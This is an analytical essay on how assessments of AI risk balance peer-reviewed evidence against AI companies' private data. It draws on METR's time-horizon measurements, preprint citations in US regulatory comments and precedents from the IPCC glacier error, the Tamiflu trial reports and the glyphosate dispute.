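# Peer-reviewed evidence and AI companies' private data in scientific assessments of AI risk

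## Published science and company data: what each can show

A scientific assessment is a report in which experts weigh the existing evidence on a question and tell decision-makers what it supports and how firmly. The experts usually run no new studies. The best-known assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and government representatives approve their summaries line by line. Since 2023, governments have also commissioned assessments of the risks of artificial intelligence, such as the risk that an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon or that its developers could lose control of it.

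Readers trust an assessment partly because they can trace its claims to published sources and check them. This is harder for AI than for the climate. The few companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier developers, know important facts about those models that outsiders do not, which economists call an information asymmetry. An assessor who uses only the published literature will often be describing last year's systems. If the assessor relies on company statements about this year's systems instead, readers have to accept much of the assessment without being able to check it.

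Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that scientific rigour calls for an emphasis on peer-reviewed research, "yet this rules out the most current proprietary ...", meaning information that companies own and do not make public. Their paper grew out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin School held in July 2024. They concluded that no single institution could meet all the demands on an international scientific assessment of AI's risks, which also include speed and the political backing of many governments.

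### Kinds of published evidence

In peer review, a few independent specialists usually check a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. They look at whether the method could answer the question, whether the conclusions follow from the results, and whether the authors have reported enough for a reader to judge. They rarely go through the raw data and almost never repeat the experiment, which for an AI paper could mean buying a great deal of computing time or getting access to a model that the authors' employer won't share. So reviewers have a decent chance of catching an unfair comparison or an inflated conclusion, but a much poorer chance of catching a bug in the analysis code.

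A preprint is a research paper that its authors make public before peer review, or without ever seeking it. Preprints are common in AI. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed. They acknowledged that they may have missed important work because such research often appears first on preprint servers. Their selection was also fifteen months old when they posted the review in February 2025, because they had closed their database search on 1 November 2023.

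Grey literature covers public documents that appear outside journals and conferences, such as government, company and nonprofit reports. For AI, the company documents matter most. Developers often publish a system card with a new model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Some also publish risk reports, which assess the dangers their models pose and how well the company manages them. Few other public sources are as current. But the company chooses the tests and which results to publish, and it may publish without review by an independent specialist. Some assessment bodies admit grey literature case by case. Pouget and colleagues cite IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, which uses it where it is relevant and credible.

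Peer review does not determine whether outsiders can check a paper's results. Other researchers may have nothing to rerun from a peer-reviewed paper about a private model, while a preprint released with its data and code can give them nearly everything they need. One of the most cited measurements in the field was first released as a preprint of this kind.

### A worked example of delay

METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do without human help. Its March 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced a measure called the time horizon. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent, it then fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a person needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a one-hour horizon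 should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert an hour, though the agent may finish much faster. METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years.

The peer-reviewed version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) appeared in December 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The wait was about nine months, which is fairly quick for academic publishing. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. Over nine months, a seven-month doubling time gives growth of 2^(9/7), or about 2.4, and a four-month doubling time gives 2^(9/4), or about 4.8. An assessor who waited for the conference would therefore have been reading about models with roughly one-fifth to two-fifths of the current horizon, unless the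 researchers updated their figures in the meantime.

Measurements from the same period allow a check on this arithmetic. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists their horizons under the original method as 56 and 289 minutes. That is a 5.2-fold increase in nine months, slightly above the top of the calculated range. The Opus 4.5 figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes, because the original test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

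The doubling time may be shorter than the four-to-seven-month range. With a larger set of 228 tasks, METR estimated it at 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over nine months, those rates give growth of about 2.6, 4.3 and 8.4 times. These estimates all come from one research group measuring one quantity, yet they differ enough that an assessor should hesitate to correct an old figure by extrapolating the trend.

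Kwa and colleagues updated the paper before the conference. Their later abstract gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of a frontier model, with a horizon of around 110 minutes, although METR had added o3 to its results only in April. That figure was out of date again by December. On 19 November, METR had added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it measured at 173 minutes, to its running web page of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

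The delay did not affect readers who were willing to use the preprint. By May 2025, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) was already building on METR's results. Outside researchers could also check the work both before and after the conference, because METR had put its analysis code and data online. In October 2026, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the line's shape from the data. It was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was thus much easier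 than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

That finding matters for comparisons between today's models and those of 2023, whose horizons were a few minutes. It matters less for the nine-month comparison above, since 56 and 289 minutes both lie where the line is close to straight. A reviewer with only a manuscript would struggle to find this problem, because finding it took the task-level data.

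Open data cannot help assess a model that outsiders have never tested. METR's running page covers only public models. In May 2026, METR added a warning to the page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so the test was already short of hard tasks about fourteen months after its introduction.

### How much unreviewed work reaches regulators

People who want to influence AI rules have mostly not waited for peer review. In the United States, a federal agency that proposes a rule generally has to invite written public comments and consider them before it decides. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected the comments on 40 AI-related proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies. They removed short comments, duplicates and mass mailings, which reduced the total from 13,698 to 2,664. They then used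 a language model to extract the citations and linked each one to the organisation that had supplied it. When compared with comments the researchers had annotated by hand, the extraction scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on a scale where 1 means no missed or false citations.

The team recorded each research article's publication status on the day the commenter submitted their comment. Preprints made up 1,867 of the 4,451 citations to research articles (41.9%). The raw share ranged from 26.4% for trade associations to 51.0% for civil society groups, but the types of commenter did not differ reliably once the researchers adjusted for comment length and the habits of individual organisations. The preprint citations referred to 921 different preprints, 401 of which (43.5%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue.

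No peer-reviewed version had yet been found for more than half of the preprints. An earlier study of computer science preprints found that up to 66% reached publication, and Tran and colleagues think the gap probably reflects how recent many of the AI preprints are. A preprint that has not passed peer review may have been rejected, may still be under review, or may never have been submitted. The researchers also say that they do not treat peer review as a measure of quality. A regulator who read only peer-reviewed work would have set aside about two in every five research citations, including many to preprints for which no reviewed version had been found.

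Comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as business comments of the same length. When businesses cited research by their own people, 64.1% of those citations were to preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities, though the business figure is based on only 117 citations. "Business" here means any company that commented, and frontier developers are a small part of that group. Still, companies with a stake in AI rules provided less evidence that others could check than organisations with less access to the systems did. The study could not count evidence that companies held but left out.

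### What companies hold, and why they withhold it

A frontier developer has test results for models that the public cannot use. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Google gave its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, a limited release and withheld it from the public. Most independent researchers could learn about the model's abilities only from Google or from the few people with access. The developer also knows what went into the training data, which matters for risk assessment because a model trained on a test's answers will look more capable than it is.

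Companies also hold records of what people ask the models to do, how often someone gets around a safeguard, what went wrong and how the company responded. An outside researcher can show in a laboratory that a certain kind of misuse is possible, but only the company can count how many of its customers have tried it. Pouget and colleagues list deployment statistics and observed impacts, along with the results of model evaluations, among the industry data that assessors would want.

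Developers also measure how fast their own research is moving, which matters because AI systems now help build their successors. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, mentions internal test suites for AI research, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of staff use of the models. The risk report summarised the results, but the underlying evidence stayed private.

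Competition is the most common reason given for keeping such things private. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) pointed out that safety research can also make a model more capable, so publishing it may help a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. METR had inside access when it assessed the pace of Anthropic's research. Before publication, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers.

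Security is a second reason not to publish, and a strong one for some material. A paper that explains exactly how a safeguard works may teach an attacker how to defeat it, and foreign governments can read published papers too. Delaney and colleagues note that research into the inner workings of models is relatively harmless to publish, while some work on resisting attacks is safer kept private. They add that writing a paper takes work and people inside a company may not bother, which probably accounts for a fair amount of the missing research.

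Legal exposure is harder to document. Pouget and colleagues list legal concerns, along with competition and conflicts of interest, among the factors that could influence what companies choose to share. A test result showing that a company knew about a danger before it released a model is as useful to a plaintiff's lawyer as to a safety assessor.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has reportedly restricted publication of its research. In April 2025 the Financial Times described new internal rules, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement to get several approvals before publishing.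 By the time-horizon arithmetic above, time horizons could grow by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 during the six-month embargo alone, before peer review begins.

Selective publication is probably a more serious problem for an assessor than the embargo, because it makes the published record misleading rather than just out of date. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that former researchers also said DeepMind had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Peer review offers no protection against this, because reviewers see only the papers that someone submits. An assessment team could read every published study carefully and still come away with too favourable a picture. How often this happened is unclear, because the accounts come from scientists who spoke to a newspaper,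 some of whom had left the company.

When a company leaves out a result, outsiders cannot tell why from the omission alone. The result might help someone build a weapon, help a competitor, or embarrass the company. Security is a convincing reason to withhold attack methods and technical detail, but a much weaker reason to withhold a headline finding, such as whether a model passed or failed a test. Commercial and legal motives deserve more suspicion when a headline finding is missing.

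### The evidence dilemma and trusted intermediaries

Governments have to decide what to do about AI while these questions remain unsettled. If they act on weak evidence, they may burden useful technology with rules aimed at the wrong danger, but strong evidence may arrive only after the harm. Writers on AI policy call this choice the evidence dilemma. The choice is hard because the abilities of AI systems advance faster than the available evidence of their effects, as Tran and colleagues note, citing the International AI Safety Report of January 2025.

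People disagree about how sincerely the evidence dilemma is invoked. Tran and colleagues observe that businesses called for "evidence-based policymaking" but cited little evidence in their own comments, and they raise the possibility that such calls serve to delay regulation. A company could make the call in good faith, and premature rules do have drawbacks. But the argument for waiting is weaker when the company asking for more evidence already has it. The dilemma exists partly because nobody yet knows what the next generation of models will do, but also because outsiders lack access to evidence that companies hold, which waiting won't change.

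Pouget and colleagues proposed giving scientific assessments access to company data through trusted intermediaries, which would receive confidential data from companies and pass on a filtered, combined or anonymised version. The interim International AI Safety Report of May 2024, for example, had no mechanism for taking in proprietary data. An intermediary would give the scientists who write such reports a regular channel, so they would not have to rely on what each company chose to send. Pouget and colleagues cited precedents in other fields, including public bodies and nonprofit industry coalitions, and suggested that the government AI safety institutes then being set up seemed well placed for the role.

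The proposal does not settle the hardest question, which is how to get companies to share damaging results. A company that can choose what it gives the intermediary can leave out its bad results, and the published summary would then present that selection under the intermediary's good name. Pouget and colleagues mention reporting requirements as a possible remedy, along with safe harbour rules, which shield a company from some legal consequences of what it discloses. One workshop participant described meaningful interest from industry in taking part, but that is weak evidence that companies would hand over anything damaging.

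Anonymising the data is also difficult because there are only a handful of frontier developers. A health agency can combine the records of hundreds of hospitals without revealing anything about any one of them, but an average across a few AI companies may hide very little, and a reader who knows the companies could often guess which of them produced an unusual result. To protect its sources, the intermediary would have to make the figures less precise, which would leave assessors with less evidence to weigh and readers with less to check.

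## Three earlier disputes: climate reports, Tamiflu and glyphosate

Scientists assessing other risks had to choose between published and private evidence long before the same question arose for AI. In 2007 the IPCC published a false prediction about Himalayan glaciers, which it had taken from outside the scientific literature. Independent reviewers of the influenza drug Tamiflu spent about four years trying to get full trial reports from its manufacturer, Roche. In 2015 two official bodies disagreed over whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer, and only one had full access to the companies' unpublished studies.

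### The IPCC's glacier error

The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science of the climate (Working Group I), the effects of climate change (II) and ways to limit it (III). In the 2007 assessment, Working Group II wrote that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. In the next sentence, the group contradicted this by predicting that the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year.

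Both sentences were wrong. Cogley, Kargel and colleagues (2010) put the real area at about 33,000 square kilometres in *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, a letter to *Science*. They calculated that the glaciers would disappear by 2035 only if they lost ice 25 times faster after 1999 than they had between 1960 and 1999.

Working Group II had cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF. Cogley and colleagues found that WWF had relied on a 1999 news story about an unpublished study, and that the study gave no date for the glaciers' disappearance. The area figures seem to come from a 1996 paper by the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov on all glaciers outside the polar regions. Kotlyakov's date was 2350, which somebody had miscopied as 2035.

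The IPCC's source may have been a magazine article rather than the WWF report it cited. Bidisha Banerjee and George Collins, writing for Yale Climate Connections (2010), matched the IPCC's wording to an April 1999 article in the Indian environmental magazine *Down to Earth*. A table in the magazine also gave one glacier's retreat as 135 metres a year. The glacier had retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, or about 23 metres a year, but the magazine had divided by 21. The IPCC's table has the same mistake, and WWF's does not. Banerjee and Collins suggest that one author pasted the magazine's text into a draft and another added the WWF citation later, when a reviewer asked for more references. They call this speculation, but it fits the evidence better than the IPCC's citation of WWF does.

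Outsiders could reconstruct all this because the IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. The United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by national science academies, to investigate. The Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) examined the comments. Six experts had reviewed the section in the first draft without criticising it. Two of the 12 expert comments on the second draft concerned the false statement. David Saltz, an ecologist, pointed out the contradiction between the two sentences, and the authors replied that they had missed it but did not change the text. Hayley Fowler, a climate scientist, doubted that the claim held for the large glaciers of the western Himalaya and supplied references. The authors replied that they could not obtain the papers.

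Banerjee and Collins report that Georg Kaser, a glaciologist and a lead author in Working Group I, says he warned the IPCC about the paragraph in 2006. But the prediction stayed in print for nearly three years. On 20 January 2010, the IPCC (2010) expressed regret that the chapter's authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. It stood by its broader conclusion that glacier loss would speed up and reduce water supplies.

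Cogley and colleagues blamed the failure to concentrate on peer-reviewed work. The InterAcademy Council put more weight on enforcement. It found that the existing rules, which required authors to check the quality of any source that was not peer-reviewed, were adequate but not always followed. A ban on such sources would also have excluded much of the evidence the IPCC used. The council cited an analysis of the 14,000 references in the IPCC's 2001 assessment. Peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of Working Group I's references, but only 59% of Working Group II's and 36% of Working Group III's. Much of what is known about cutting emissions comes from company reports, industry journals and international agencies.

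The council's argument is stronger. Working Group I had documented glacier melt accurately in the same assessment, and two reviewers had given the chapter's authors reason to check again. The authors needed to read the material they already had, and a stricter rule about sources would not have made them do so.

### What the IPCC now does with unpublished sources

The InterAcademy Council recommended that the IPCC give authors more guidance on judging sources that are not peer-reviewed, list the types of source it will not accept, and label the sources in its reports that are not peer-reviewed. Many respondents to the council's questionnaire wanted the list of unacceptable sources to include proprietary data, along with blogs, press releases and reports by advocacy groups.

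In May 2011 the IPCC adopted new rules that did not go that far (IPCC, 2011). Its report authors must give priority to peer-reviewed work, but they may use reports from governments, industry and research institutions if they check the quality themselves. The rules exclude blogs, social media, broadcasts and scientific results passed on in private. They also treat newspapers and magazines as generally invalid sources of scientific information, but they do not name proprietary data among the excluded or generally invalid sources.

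A task group of the IPCC (2011) called it impractical to mark sources, because some institutes review their reports more thoroughly than some journals review papers, and because sorting thousands of titles would take staff time and produce misjudgements. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–13 May 2011* (2011), delegates to the panel raised the same difficulty over reports from the World Bank and the International Energy Agency, and agreed to leave the marks out. The objection is fair, but readers lost something useful. A simpler mark could have shown whether a reader can obtain the source, which takes no judgement about quality. In an assessment of AI, that mark would often be more informative than the one the panel rejected.

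The current IPCC (2013) procedures restate the panel's rules for documents that are not public. An author who wants to use such a document must send a copy to the working group's support staff. The heads of the working group then supply it to any reviewer who asks during the review, and the secretariat keeps a copy after publication in case someone reports an error. The task group's draft would also have put these documents on the web for readers, but the panel promised access only to reviewers in the version it adopted.

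Most frontier developers would find even that too much. About 2,500 experts reviewed the 2007 assessment, and under the present rule any of them could have asked for a confidential document. A company with a secret test result would have to assume that a competitor might read it. The IPCC can offer these terms because it rarely depends on companies' secrets. An AI assessment that adopted the same terms would in practice use only public documents.

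The IPCC's timetable would also be too slow for AI. To be cited in its latest full assessment, the sixth, a paper had to be accepted by a journal about one to three months before the authors completed their final draft (IPCC, 2024). That is a generous deadline for a report citing more than 66,000 sources, but the whole process typically takes five to seven years, as Pouget and colleagues note. A measurement of the best AI model would not stay useful until the next assessment, as a glacier estimate can. The IPCC's correction procedure does not cover findings that appear after the deadline, only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had.

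### Tamiflu: the published trials

Tamiflu is Roche's brand name for oseltamivir, a drug that blocks an enzyme the influenza virus uses to spread from infected cells. GlaxoSmithKline makes a similar drug, zanamivir. European governments stockpiled Tamiflu during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never used most of it, according to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* (2011).

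Governments hoped that Tamiflu would also keep people out of hospital, since shortening ordinary influenza by a day would hardly have justified the expense. The main evidence that it would was a 2003 analysis by Kaiser and colleagues, which pooled ten trials sponsored by Roche. Among patients with confirmed influenza, 0.7% of those who took the drug were hospitalised, compared with 1.7% of those who took a placebo. Only two of the ten trials had appeared in full in journals.

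Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, relied on that pooled analysis in its 2006 review of the drugs. In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that the reviewers had accepted the results of eight trials they had not seen. The reviewers then asked Roche for the data.

In *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012) describe clinical study reports as standardised documents that give the most complete record of how a trial was planned and run and what it found. Drug companies submit them to regulators, and both companies and regulators had traditionally kept them confidential. Doshi and colleagues recount how they tried and failed to get the full Tamiflu reports from Roche.

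A journal paper is a poor substitute for a clinical study report. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* (2012) describes a comparison of the two by IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medical treatments, based on 268 studies from 16 of its drug assessments. IQWiG checked whether each available document gave complete information on 12 items, such as how the researchers assigned patients to groups and what side effects they saw. Clinical study reports were complete on 90% of the items and journal papers on 46%. Most of the papers had been peer reviewed, which evidently had not made their authors report the missing details.

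The authorship of the Tamiflu papers was also in doubt. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* recounts allegations that medical writers in contact with Roche's marketing department had drafted them under instructions to promote the drug. At least one of the named academics denied the allegations.

### Tamiflu: the full trial reports

The European Medicines Agency released parts of some reports, and in 2013, after a public campaign led by the medical journal *BMJ*, Roche handed over the rest of what the reviewers had asked for. Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) obtained 107 clinical study reports from the agency and the two manufacturers for their review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*. Their main analysis used 20 trials of oseltamivir, with 9,623 participants, and 26 trials of zanamivir, with 14,628.

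The table compares their findings on Tamiflu with older ones. The older hospital and chest figures come from Kaiser and colleagues, and the older symptom figures come from two reviews of healthy adults that *The Value of Neuraminidase Inhibitors* compares.

| Outcome | Earlier pooled estimates | Jefferson and colleagues (adults) |
|---|---|---|
| First relief of symptoms | 13.3 or 21.3 hours sooner | 16.8 hours sooner |
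| Hospital admission | 59% lower, in confirmed influenza | No significant difference, in all patients treated |
| Chest complications | 55% fewer that needed antibiotics, in confirmed influenza | 1 percentage point less pneumonia, but the diagnoses were unverified |

The estimate of Tamiflu's effect on symptoms hardly changed from the published one. Patients taking the drug began to feel better after 6.3 days instead of 7. This was the benefit that mattered least to governments. The evidence for the larger benefits, fewer hospital admissions and less pneumonia, became much weaker.

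The longer documents added detail about how the trials diagnosed pneumonia. Treating 100 adults with Tamiflu appeared to prevent one case. But the trials did not define pneumonia, and many diagnoses relied on what patients reported. In the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, the effect was not significant. Jefferson and colleagues therefore concluded that the trials could not establish whether the drug prevents complications.

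The reviewers also found that Tamiflu raised the share of treated adults who felt nausea by 3.66 percentage points and the share who vomited by 4.56. That is about one extra case of nausea for every 28 adults treated and one extra case of vomiting for every 22. Among people who took the drug to prevent influenza, there was about one extra psychiatric problem for every 94.

Critics object that the 2014 reviewers counted everyone who received Tamiflu, including people who turned out not to have influenza. The drug could hardly help those people, so including them makes it look less effective. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (2016) cites a later analysis, funded by an unrestricted grant from Roche, which found that symptoms ended about a day sooner in patients with confirmed infections and found no benefit in the others. Part of the contrast in the table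 therefore comes from comparing different groups of patients.

The reviewers had reasons for their choice, though. Trials diagnosed influenza partly by a fourfold rise in antibodies, and Jefferson and colleagues found that this rise was less common in patients who took the drug. If the drug affects who counts as infected, the infected patients in the two groups may not be comparable, even though the trials assigned everyone at random. Doctors also often prescribe the drug before a test has confirmed influenza.

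The dispute has continued. *From neuraminidase inhibitors to novel mechanisms* (2026) describes the benefits as contested and cites pooled records of more than 29,000 patients with pandemic influenza, in which early treatment was associated with a lower risk of death. Those records do not come from randomised trials, so patients treated early may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The manufacturers had sponsored every trial in the 2014 review, so a reviewer who refused to use company evidence could have said almost nothing about Tamiflu (oseltamivir). But reviewers who trusted the company's summary gave governments more confidence in the drug than the trials supported. With full access, the 2014 reviewers could see how weak some of the trials were, but they could not correct the flaws. In 11 of the oseltamivir studies, for instance, the placebo did not look identical to the drug,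 so some participants may have guessed which one they were taking.

Giving only regulators access to trial data was not enough either. The European Medicines Agency and the United States Food and Drug Administration could both demand Tamiflu trial data from Roche. The European agency stated in its product information that the drug significantly reduced complications, but the American agency approved a label stating that it had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial infections. As long as the trial reports stayed confidential, outsiders had no good way to tell which agency had judged them better.

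### Glyphosate: two agencies, two conclusions

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup, a weedkiller made by Monsanto, which Bayer has since bought. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard to humans.

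IARC considers only published studies and other publicly available documents. EFSA also had the safety studies that manufacturers must submit to get a pesticide approved in the European Union. The two sets of evidence overlapped, so the private studies may not explain why the agencies reached different conclusions. IARC used several company studies of mice and rats because the United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or a joint United Nations panel on pesticides had already published details of them. IARC declined to rely on a 2015 review with summary tables from other company studies, because the tables gave too little information to evaluate the experiments.

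IARC and EFSA disagreed even about studies they had both seen. In some mouse studies, tumours became more common as the dose rose. IARC gave weight to statistical tests for this trend across all the doses. EFSA relied more on comparing each treated group with the untreated mice, and on how often the same tumours had appeared in untreated mice in earlier experiments. On that basis, it judged that the tumours were probably due to chance. More data would not by itself have settled which approach was right.

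IARC and EFSA also considered different substances. IARC included studies of finished weedkillers, which contain other chemicals that help glyphosate get into the plant. EFSA assessed glyphosate alone, because national authorities in the European Union assess the finished products. A mixture can damage cells even when its main ingredient alone does not, so both agencies could have been right about what they examined.

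IARC and EFSA asked different questions about glyphosate, but that only partly explains their disagreement. IARC asks whether a substance is a cancer hazard, meaning that it can cause cancer under some circumstances. EFSA also estimates the risk at the levels people are likely to encounter. The two conclusions would have been compatible if EFSA had said only that the risk was low, but it also concluded that a cancer hazard was unlikely, which contradicted IARC's finding.

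The agricultural economist Charles Benbrook (2019) tried to measure the effect of the evidence base by comparing IARC with the EPA, which also disagreed with it. He counted the tests of genetic damage that each agency had listed. The EPA relied mostly on unpublished company studies, 99% of which found no damage, while IARC relied mostly on peer-reviewed studies, 70% of which found damage. But the company studies had mostly tested pure glyphosate, and IARC gave heavy weight to finished products, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of who paid for a study from the effect of what it tested. Benbrook has also served as an expert witness for people suing Monsanto.

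IARC's rule also excluded unpublished research that did not come from companies. Researchers at United States government institutes were following more than 50,000 people licensed to apply pesticides, and by 2015 they had unpublished results showing no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer at the centre of the dispute. Aaron Blair, who chaired IARC's panel, knew of these results. Reuters reported in 2017 that he had testified that the data would have made a "probably carcinogenic" classification less likely. The results appeared in a journal later that year, more than two years after IARC's decision.

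### Access to the glyphosate studies and a retraction

Outsiders could not easily check EFSA's conclusion at first, because EFSA refused to release important parts of the company studies. Four members of the European Parliament and a campaigner, Anthony Tweedale, challenged the refusals in two separate cases. In March 2019 the General Court of the European Union annulled EFSA's decisions in both. The judges held that the studies concerned emissions into the environment, and that under EU law the public interest in disclosing such information outweighs a company's commercial interests. Since March 2021, a newer EU law has required EFSA to publish the studies that companies submit, except for details that qualify as confidential.

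Peer review had not kept company influence out of the published literature either. In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* that found that Roundup posed no health risk to humans in normal use. It became one of the most cited papers on glyphosate. Internal emails released in 2017 during American lawsuits suggested that Monsanto employees had written much of the review. In one email, a Monsanto scientist described the paper as a case in which outside experts had edited and signed the company's text.

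The journal retracted the review in late 2025. Its co-editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg, cited Monsanto employees' apparent undisclosed role in the review and its reliance on unpublished Monsanto studies for its conclusions about cancer. The retraction does not show that those studies were wrong, and regulators could read the originals. But for 25 years other readers had treated the review as independent, peer-reviewed evidence when it was largely Monsanto's account of its own data.

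There is less reason to blame hidden data for the glyphosate dispute than for the Tamiflu one, because much of the disagreement would have remained even with full disclosure. Disclosure would still have let other scientists see where the disagreement lay. An assessor who excluded company studies would have missed most of the long-term animal experiments, which companies had paid for because the law required them. But simply trusting the companies' account of those experiments would have left an assessor with no way to guard against a paper like the one from 2000.

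### Where the comparison with AI fails

Medicine is a popular model for AI safety, and the United Nations scientific panel on AI has also appealed to pharmaceutical testing. But a drug regulator can keep a product off the market until the company supplies full trial data. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, has no such licensing system for AI models. The Cochrane reviewers knew the Tamiflu reports existed because companies had to write them for regulators, whereas an AI assessor may not know which tests a developer has run.

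Tamiflu also stayed the same during the dispute. Results from trials in the late 1990s still applied to the drug that pharmacies sold in 2014, so the reports were still useful after four years of argument. A frontier developer may replace its best model several times in that period. If a court ordered the release of today's test results in 2030, they would help historians and perhaps show whether the company had been honest, but an assessor would learn little from them about the models then in use.

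Clinical study reports follow a standard structure, and most company studies of pesticides follow internationally agreed methods. AI developers have no equally settled format for reporting tests. A model's score can change with the instructions it receives, the software tools it can use and the time it has to work. Even with full access to a company's results, assessors might therefore be unable to compare them with another company's.

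Outside researchers can often retest a public AI model within days, whereas nobody could cheaply rerun the Tamiflu trials, which involved thousands of patients. But they can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access. Glyphosate researchers did not face this restriction, because any laboratory can buy the chemical.

The glyphosate dispute over ingredients and products does apply to AI. Companies sell a model together with filters, instructions and monitoring, and they can test it with or without them. A test of the bare model shows what someone might do after getting past the safeguards, while a test of the finished product shows what an ordinary customer can do. Two assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model because one tested it with the safeguards and the other without.

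## The International AI Safety Report: an assessment from public sources

The International AI Safety Report is the closest equivalent in AI to the IPCC's assessments. Its writers work from public documents, so readers can look up the source behind a claim, but the writers learn about the newest models mainly from what companies decide to publish.

The project began in November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom. The countries there agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI. The UK then commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it, according to the UK Government's web page *International AI Safety Report* (2024). Bengio's team published an interim report in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed in October and November 2025, and a second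 full report in February 2026.

### Who controls the text

The UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (February 2024) sets out the rules for the first report. The Chair makes the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. Each participating country nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. Panel members cannot block a sentence, but those who still disagree with the near-final version can have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

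In a press release about the rules, the UK Government named the IPCC as an inspiration. Governments approve the IPCC's findings line by line, which is slow but gives the findings political weight. By contrast, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim report, came out only six months after the summit, with a disclaimer that it did not represent the views of any government that had supported it. Later editions carry the same disclaimer.

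Governments can also stop taking part in a project that does not bind them. The United States nominated a panel member for the first full edition of Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The countries that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) name in the second edition do not include the United States, although most frontier developers have their headquarters there.

The writers come mostly from universities, research institutes and nonprofits. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, jointly provide the secretariat. The UK holds the copyright. Bengio wrote in the foreword to the interim report that the UK had agreed to the scientists' complete independence. The rules support this independence by limiting the secretariat to administration, advice and collecting the panel's comments.

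### Choosing sources without peer review

Under the 2024 rules, writers may cite some sources that lack peer review, because the field moves quickly, but they must cite "only high-quality sources". The rules do not define quality, but Bengio listed six criteria for it in the interim report. The table applies these criteria to a typical system card.

| Criterion in the interim report | Could a system card meet it? |
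|---|---|
| Makes an original contribution that advances the field | Usually. The card may contain the only test results for a new model. |
| Engages comprehensively with the scientific literature and interprets it accurately | Rarely. A card cites the tests it uses but seldom reviews other people's findings. |
| Discusses possible objections in good faith | Sometimes, though the company chooses which objections to raise. |
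| Describes its methods clearly and discusses the choice of methods critically | In part. Companies hold back some details of dangerous tests for security reasons. |
| Highlights the limitations of its methods | Yes, if the company is candid. |
| Has influenced the scientific community | Easily. Researchers who study the model will cite its card. |

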